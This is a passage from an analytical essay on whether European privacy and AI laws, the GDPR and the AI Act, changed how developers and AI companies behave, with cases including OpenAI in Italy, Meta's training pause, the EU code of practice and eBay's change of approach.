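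The GDPR was one of those events. Janßen and colleagues counted mentions of it on the same forum and on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Mentions jumped in the quarter when the law took effect and then declined.

Developers' attention to ethics seems to have risen with the news and faded afterwards, but they may also have stopped asking questions because they had the answers. A developer who learned in May 2018 how to delete a user's data might still have been doing so conscientiously in 2019 without needing to post about it. The forum evidence is better at showing what started the discussion than whether developers' concern lasted after it ended.

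Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, keep a record of the work developers do. Franke, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance in Open-Source Software*, analysed 31,462 pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers review before accepting. Changes related to the GDPR involved more coding and reviewing than other changes. They also surveyed 56 open-source developers, who tended to see the GDPR negatively and complained about its cost, the time it took and the difficulty of knowing whether they had complied.

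The extra reviewing might raise ethical salience, since several people have to look at a change and discuss what the software does with personal data. The complaints suggest that it often felt like an imposition, but someone who resents the GDPR may still notice, after repeated reviews, that a new feature stores more data than it needs. The study identified GDPR work by searching for changes connected with the law, so it would miss a developer who now routinely collects less data and never mentions the regulation.

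Cooter's test for an internalised norm was whether people uphold it even when they lose more than they gain by doing so. Among the websites, the foreign ones with foreign audiences come closest to that situation, because nobody could fine them under the GDPR for keeping their trackers. They cut trackers the least and were the first to exceed their old levels. The cuts they made in May 2018 don't seem to reflect a lasting change in their operators' values, although the staff who cared about privacy may not have been the ones who made decisions about trackers.

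Where the cuts lasted longer, as with cookies on sites that the GDPR covers, the legal duty was still in force, so we can't tell whether those companies had formed a habit or were still just complying with the law. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 could help us find out, because they would move the strict rules on cookies into the more flexible GDPR. If companies become free to set some cookies without asking users, researchers can count how many add them and how soon.

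## How European rules have reached AI companies

Most websites responded to the GDPR with small, short-lived changes, but the law affected AI companies later and more abruptly. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. The GDPR already applied to language models because they learn from huge amounts of text, much of it about identifiable people.

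Two weeks later, Garante Privacy's press release *ChatGPT* (2023) listed what OpenAI had to do to return. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data and ask users their age. To justify training on users' chats, it had to rely on consent or legitimate interests rather than its contract with them. It also had to let people object to training on their data, even if they had never used ChatGPT, and have false statements about themselves corrected or erased.

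ChatGPT became available again in Italy on 28 April. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) quotes the Garante as saying that OpenAI's new information had reached Europeans and "in some cases, also non-European users". Together with Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* and a news report by ThePrint, it shows fairly clearly which users received what.

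| Change | Who got it |
|---|---|
| A switch to keep new chats out of training | All users worldwide |
| A form for objecting to the use of one's data in training | People in Europe |
| An age check at sign-up | People in Italy |
| A "welcome back" page linking to the new privacy information | People in Italy |

The switch is the best candidate for a *de facto* Brussels effect. OpenAI's *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* announced it for everyone, although the Italian order gave the company no duty towards users in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Will Let Users Decide Whether AI Will Train on Their Data* (2023) dates the announcement to 25 April, three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy. But the same announcement promised a subscription for professionals who needed more control over their data, so business customers' concerns may have mattered as much as the Garante.

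OpenAI also designed the switch grudgingly, since users who turned off training lost their chat history too. BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Big Privacy Upgrade* credits regulators' pressure for the first controls and reports that OpenAI didn't properly separate the two settings until April 2024. The European objection form was worse, because it asked people for detailed personal information and for prompts showing that ChatGPT had used their data.

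### The fine that a court annulled

The Garante kept investigating, and in November 2024 it decided to fine OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without an adequate legal basis, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Garante also faulted the company for not reporting the 2023 breach, lacking age checks and not running the public information campaign the regulator had ordered.

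A Rome court annulled the Garante's decision on 18 March 2026 without ruling on the accusations against OpenAI. Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it is established. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, but the Irish regulator recognised its Irish subsidiary as one in February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings. The judge held, in Tribunale di Roma (2026), that the Garante should then have sent the file to Ireland. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the accusations remain open and that the Irish regulator will presumably take them up.

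Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up GDPR enforcement against generative AI as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". That seems to leave out the Garante's 2025 fine of €5 million against the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot. In July 2026 the Garante also fined the owner of Character.AI, another chatbot service, €158,000. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, the company's failings included producing its data protection impact assessment late.

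So fines can hardly explain what OpenAI did. The ban led it to change the product within a month, while the fine came a year and a half later and was overturned by the first court to review it. The GDPR had applied for four and a half years when ChatGPT launched, yet Cross-Border Data Forum says the launch showed a "clear disregard for basic data protection requirements". If the GDPR had already led American AI developers to put privacy first, OpenAI should have settled the legal basis for training before the launch. Perhaps its engineers did care about privacy but thought of it as security, as many developers do. The idea of a legal basis comes from law, and engineers' tools don't prompt them to establish one.

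### When the model itself is personal data

The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, for the common position on AI that they needed. The Board responded in December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024.

The first question was whether a trained model still contains personal data, and the Board answered that it depends on the model. A developer can call a model anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set, by attacking the model or just querying it, is insignificant. Suppose the shop-software company trains its reply-drafting model on three years of messages, and a tester who types in a shopper's name gets back the sentence about chemotherapy. Deleting the messages would not be enough, because the company would still hold the shopper's data in the model.

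The Board also accepted that legitimate interests can justify training if the company passes a three-step test. The company must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, it must have no less intrusive way to pursue it, and the interests of the people whose data it uses must not outweigh its own. The last step takes into account what those people could reasonably expect. For example, a customer who wrote in about a refund has a decent argument that she didn't expect her message to be used to train a chatbot. If a company trained a model unlawfully and the model isn't anonymous, using it may be unlawful too, and in the worst case a regulator could order the company to delete it.

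The Opinion affects developers' work unusually directly, because someone has to attack the model and examine its output. An engineer who finds details of a stranger's illness there may well notice such things sooner next time. But the Opinion guides regulators and sets no fixed pass mark, and we don't know how many companies run such tests because of it.

Meta planned to start training its models in June 2024 on European adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, but paused after the Irish regulator, acting for its counterparts, asked it to. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would go ahead, and said the Opinion had confirmed that its original approach was lawful. Training began in late May, days after a court in Cologne refused to stop it.

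The Irish regulator credited the delay with better notices, a simpler objection form and more filtering of personal data. These changes benefited users, but Meta maintained that it had been right all along and gave American users no equivalent form, which doesn't suggest a change of priorities. Meta had resumed training the previous September in the UK, where the rules were nearly identical, so the eight-month difference came from the regulators rather than the text of the law.

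### Borrowed forms and borrowed staff

The AI Act also adopted some of the GDPR's procedures. Under the GDPR, a company planning high-risk processing of personal data must describe what it will do, argue that this is necessary and proportionate, set out the risks to people and list its safeguards. Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain users of high-risk AI to produce a similar document, called a fundamental rights impact assessment. They must say who the system will affect, how it could harm those people, which humans will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong. If a GDPR assessment already covers part of this, the new assessment builds on it.

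The change in subject could matter more than the change in form. A bank that assesses its lending model under the GDPR mostly thinks about customers' data. Article 27 of the AI Act would also require it to consider whether the model unfairly rejects some groups. If impact assessments do make people think, the Act could lead companies to consider fairness, as supporters believe the GDPR did with privacy. If Waldman is right about these assessments, the Act will just add a second document that nobody reads. The EU has postponed this duty along with the others for high-risk systems, so we can't yet study any assessments required by the Act.

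Companies have also assigned privacy staff to AI governance. The International Association of Privacy Professionals reported in 2024 that 69% of the chief privacy officers it surveyed had been given responsibility for AI governance. The association has an interest in showing that its members matter, but individual cases fit the figure. At eBay, for example, chief privacy officer Anna Zeiter's team had been implementing the AI Act for two years, according to *EU AI Act hasn't had a 'Brussels effect,' eBay privacy chief says* (Whitford, 2025), a report from the association's conference.

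The least noticed way the GDPR shapes AI is probably through the staff who handle ethical questions. A developer with a question about bias may have to take it to someone who spent the past eight years on consent forms and data retention. That person knows how to get a review into a launch schedule, which fairness specialists often don't, but may also see every problem as one about data. Developers would then hear about privacy first and most often, and rank it first without having considered whether it matters more than fairness.

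### The 2022 forecasts

Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecasts while the AI Act was a draft and before ChatGPT existed. The forecasts were specific enough to check, at least in part.

| Forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Companies will probably extend some duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management and record-keeping, beyond the EU | Too early to test, because the EU has postponed those duties |
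| Developers of foundation models may build in EU requirements so that products based on them comply | Most large American developers signed the EU's code of practice, but Meta refused |
| There is a modest chance that labels on AI-generated content will spread, because removing them would look dishonest | China and California have passed labelling laws of their own, so labels outside the EU prove little |
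| China is likelier than the United States to pass EU-style laws | China has regulated algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots separately; Colorado passed a law that resembles the AI Act |

They expected the clearest effects from the rules for high-risk systems, which have since been postponed, and estimated that these systems made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* expected the Act's reach to vary widely between sectors and doubted that Europe alone would set a comprehensive standard. The Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) predicted that large American companies would generally comply with the Act even in the United States.

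The code of practice for general-purpose AI models is the best test so far of how European rules reach AI companies. The European Commission published it in July 2025 to help developers meet their duties under the AI Act, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, though the duties apply whether or not a company signs. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

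Under the safety chapter, developers of the most capable models need a written framework describing which risks they test for and what they will do when a model becomes too dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI published such frameworks in 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, so on this point the EU largely adopted what companies were already doing.

One later revision does match the code. Two months after the code came out, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, which is one of four risks that the code requires signatories to assess. The company described the addition as building on its own research, though the code could also have prompted it. In April 2025, before the code came out, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks that its framework tracks, but it still signed the code.

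If the AI Act has a *de facto* effect, it is most likely to be on safety testing. A company trains a large model once for the whole world, and a test of whether the model helps people build a weapon has the same result everywhere, so testing separately by region would make no sense.

Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reports that some had published only a paragraph or two, far less than the law requires. It suggests they may have been taking advantage of the year before the Commission could enforce the duty. Signing the code hadn't prevented this. The Center for AI Policy had worried about whether American companies would comply at home, but some of them didn't fully comply even in Europe.

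### Versions for Europe only

Companies have also responded to European law by releasing products later in Europe or offering them on different terms. Google's first chatbot, Bard, reached the EU about four months after the United States, once Google had answered the Irish regulator's questions about privacy. Meta kept its AI assistant out of the EU until March 2025. Its licence for the Llama 4 models gives no rights to companies based in the EU, though they may use products that others build on the models. Apple also held back AI features in the EU in 2024, but it blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

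An opinion piece in The Brussels Times, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, notes that some American firms responded to the EU's law on online platforms by redesigning only the services that Europeans see.

Offering a tool only in Europe is evidence against a change in a company's priorities. As with access requests, most of the expense is in building the tool. Once an objection form works for Europeans, opening it to Americans would mainly mean losing the data they withdraw. A company that had come to think people should have a say in how their data is used would accept some of that loss rather than do only what the law requires. The same company can take both approaches, as OpenAI did when it released its worldwide switch and its Europe-only form in the same week.

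This argument applies only to whoever made the decision. The product team may have overruled engineers who wanted to include everyone. Restricting a protection to Europe makes sincere concern among the company's leaders unlikely, but extending it worldwide is very little evidence of good intentions, since that can be the cheaper option.

### A hundred companies and one denial

In July 2026 Euronews reported that the AI Act was changing companies' rules "from Washington to Tokyo". Hajdari's article, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, summarises Thomson Reuters Foundation research on 2,973 companies. Of those that cited the Act in their governance disclosures, 47% had their headquarters outside the EU.

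That percentage represents few companies. Of the 2,973 in the sample, only 13% (about 386) had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those (about 205) mentioned the AI Act. The 47% based outside the EU therefore amount to about 96 companies, or around 3% of the whole sample. About 34 of these (35%) are American, and just over half of the American companies are in information technology.

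Hajdari also writes that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but their location doesn't exempt them. The Act covers any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, as Hajdari explains later in the article. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, warns against confusing the Act's extraterritorial reach with companies' voluntary adoption of EU rules. A Californian firm may cite the Act only because it sells to German hospitals, so the citation can't show whether the firm follows the same rules at home.

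The companies' practices are weaker than the rules they cite would suggest. Only 12.4% of the companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and fewer than one in four assessed whether their AI could harm employees' rights. Non-EU companies that cite the Act did better than EU companies on strategy and board oversight, perhaps because they are mostly large technology firms. EU companies did better on staff training, by 49.4% to 40.6%. Training was also one of the few things the Act already required of ordinary companies at the time, under its article on AI literacy. Companies may therefore respond more to duties already in force than to upcoming ones, though the gap could have other causes.

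Whitford reports that Zeiter, of eBay, took the opposite view in April 2025, saying that the AI Act had not had a Brussels effect and that the GDPR had done more to standardise practice. Her team at first treated the Act as a "global gold standard". Until a few months before the conference it still had one set of best practices in mind, but it then switched to separate plans for the United States, the UK, the EU and Australia.

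The eBay executive's account is more informative than the count of citations because it describes a decision and its reversal, though one executive can't speak for an industry. eBay at first acted as Bradford's theory predicts, then stopped when other countries didn't pass similar laws. On the same panel, TikTok's head of legal, Jonathan Lin, described how a company might keep one policy for strictly regulated regions and another for the rest. A product would then pass through a "gate" before entering the stricter region, and the company might have to retrain the model. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected this kind of expense to discourage separate versions, but Lin presented separate versions as an option.

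The two reports are consistent with each other, because a hundred companies can cite the AI Act while running different systems in different countries. eBay could be one of them. Neither report covers what engineers think.

### Laws modelled on the AI Act

Governments outside the EU copied the GDPR quickly but have been slow to copy the AI Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, a survey by a researcher at the Washington think tank CEPA, names Peru as the main exception and finds only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill, however, had lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. In late 2024, Brazil's Senate approved a bill that sorts AI systems by risk and sent it to the lower house. Industry had already weakened some of the bill's provisions for high-risk systems. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand preferred lighter rules. Norway is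 adopting the Act itself, but it takes over much EU law anyway as a member of the European Economic Area.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, uses European terms, with duties for "high-impact" systems and for transparency, but its content is much milder. It has no ban comparable to the EU's ban on social scoring, and it doesn't require an outside audit. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000, while the EU's ceiling for the most serious breaches is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The law also comes with tax breaks and research money for Korean AI companies. Researchers who counted the act as an EU-style law would greatly overestimate its likely effect.

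In the United States, the borrowing has happened at the state level. Colorado's 2024 law used the EU's category of high-risk systems and required impact assessments from companies that use such systems for decisions about jobs or loans. The state postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect. California passed a narrower law that year on the most capable models. Developers of these models must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, much as they promise to under the EU's code. The code itself drew on frameworks that Californian companies had written, so it's hard to say whether California borrowed from the EU or the reverse.

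This is close to the selective borrowing that Crum predicted, using a theory called experimentalist governance. On that theory, countries may end up with similar rules because those rules worked, without any of them leading. Crum adds that AI companies may want some regulation, since customers won't trust the products on the companies' word alone. He also notes that the AI Act is mostly about procedure and leaves much of its content open. A country can therefore copy the procedure and choose its own content, which should worry anyone who hopes that the Act will spread values.

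The sharpest criticism comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation and counts large technology companies among its funders. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, which ITIF issued with its affiliate, the Center for Data Innovation (2026), calls the spread of EU rules "regulatory imperialism". ITIF argues that poorer countries copy the GDPR because they depend on European trade and investment, and because the EU lets personal data flow freely only to countries whose protection the Commission judges adequate, rather than out of conviction. India, Kenya and South Africa had passed GDPR-style laws but still had no adequacy decision when ITIF wrote.

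Some of its evidence is weak. The report cites a study which found that data restrictions reduced South Africa's output by 9.1% between 2013 and 2018, but the GDPR began to apply only in May 2018, so it can explain almost none of that. The claim about coercion is more plausible, and it matters here whether or not the laws were harmful. If Kenya adopted European rules to keep its access to European data, its law doesn't show what Kenyans think about privacy.

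The ITIF makes a similar complaint on behalf of American companies. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, points out that the Act bases its fines on a company's worldwide turnover. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, so the maximum fine of 7% would be almost $20 billion, more than the $13 billion a year that it expected from AI. The 7% ceiling applies only to the banned practices, however, and the ceiling for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models is 3%. Even so, fines this large are enough to explain a legal department's interest in the Act, whether or not anybody at Microsoft has changed their ethical priorities.

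### After the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen both laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The part on AI passed in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices to August 2028. The delay was partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. Hajdari's article still gave August 2026 as the date, and some compliance departments had presumably planned for it.

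The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor also published a joint opinion on the proposed amendment in January. Judge-Raza and Leong (2026) discuss the opinion in *EU AI Act Conformity Key For Cos. Despite Enforcement Delay*. An amendment to a law about AI products went to privacy regulators first, much as a question about AI inside a company now goes to the privacy team.

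The July amendment doesn't include the changes to the GDPR, which were in a separate proposal. Those changes would write into law that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, which is roughly the position in Opinion 28/2024. They would also make an exception for sensitive data that ends up in a training set despite efforts to keep it out. The shop-software company could more easily justify using the shopper's refund message, but it would still have to weigh her interests and let her object.

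The delay is the closest thing so far to an experiment in relaxing a law to see which companies carry on as before, but there is no good evidence yet either way. *The AI Act's longer runway is an opportunity to build governance* (Bartoletti, October 2026) urged companies to use the extra time to build governance that outlasts changing deadlines. Judge-Raza and Leong give similar advice in their headline. These articles are weak evidence that some companies have eased off. People rarely write them when everyone is carrying on as before, but governance advisers and lawyers would recommend more governance in any case.

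The only documented retreat is eBay's, which came before the Omnibus. eBay stopped applying European standards as a global default, but didn't say it had lowered its standards in Europe. At the time, the AI Act was getting stricter in stages and the GDPR hadn't changed, but eBay had changed its view of how many other countries would follow the EU. For companies outside the EU, expectations about other countries may matter more than any change the EU makes to its own deadlines.
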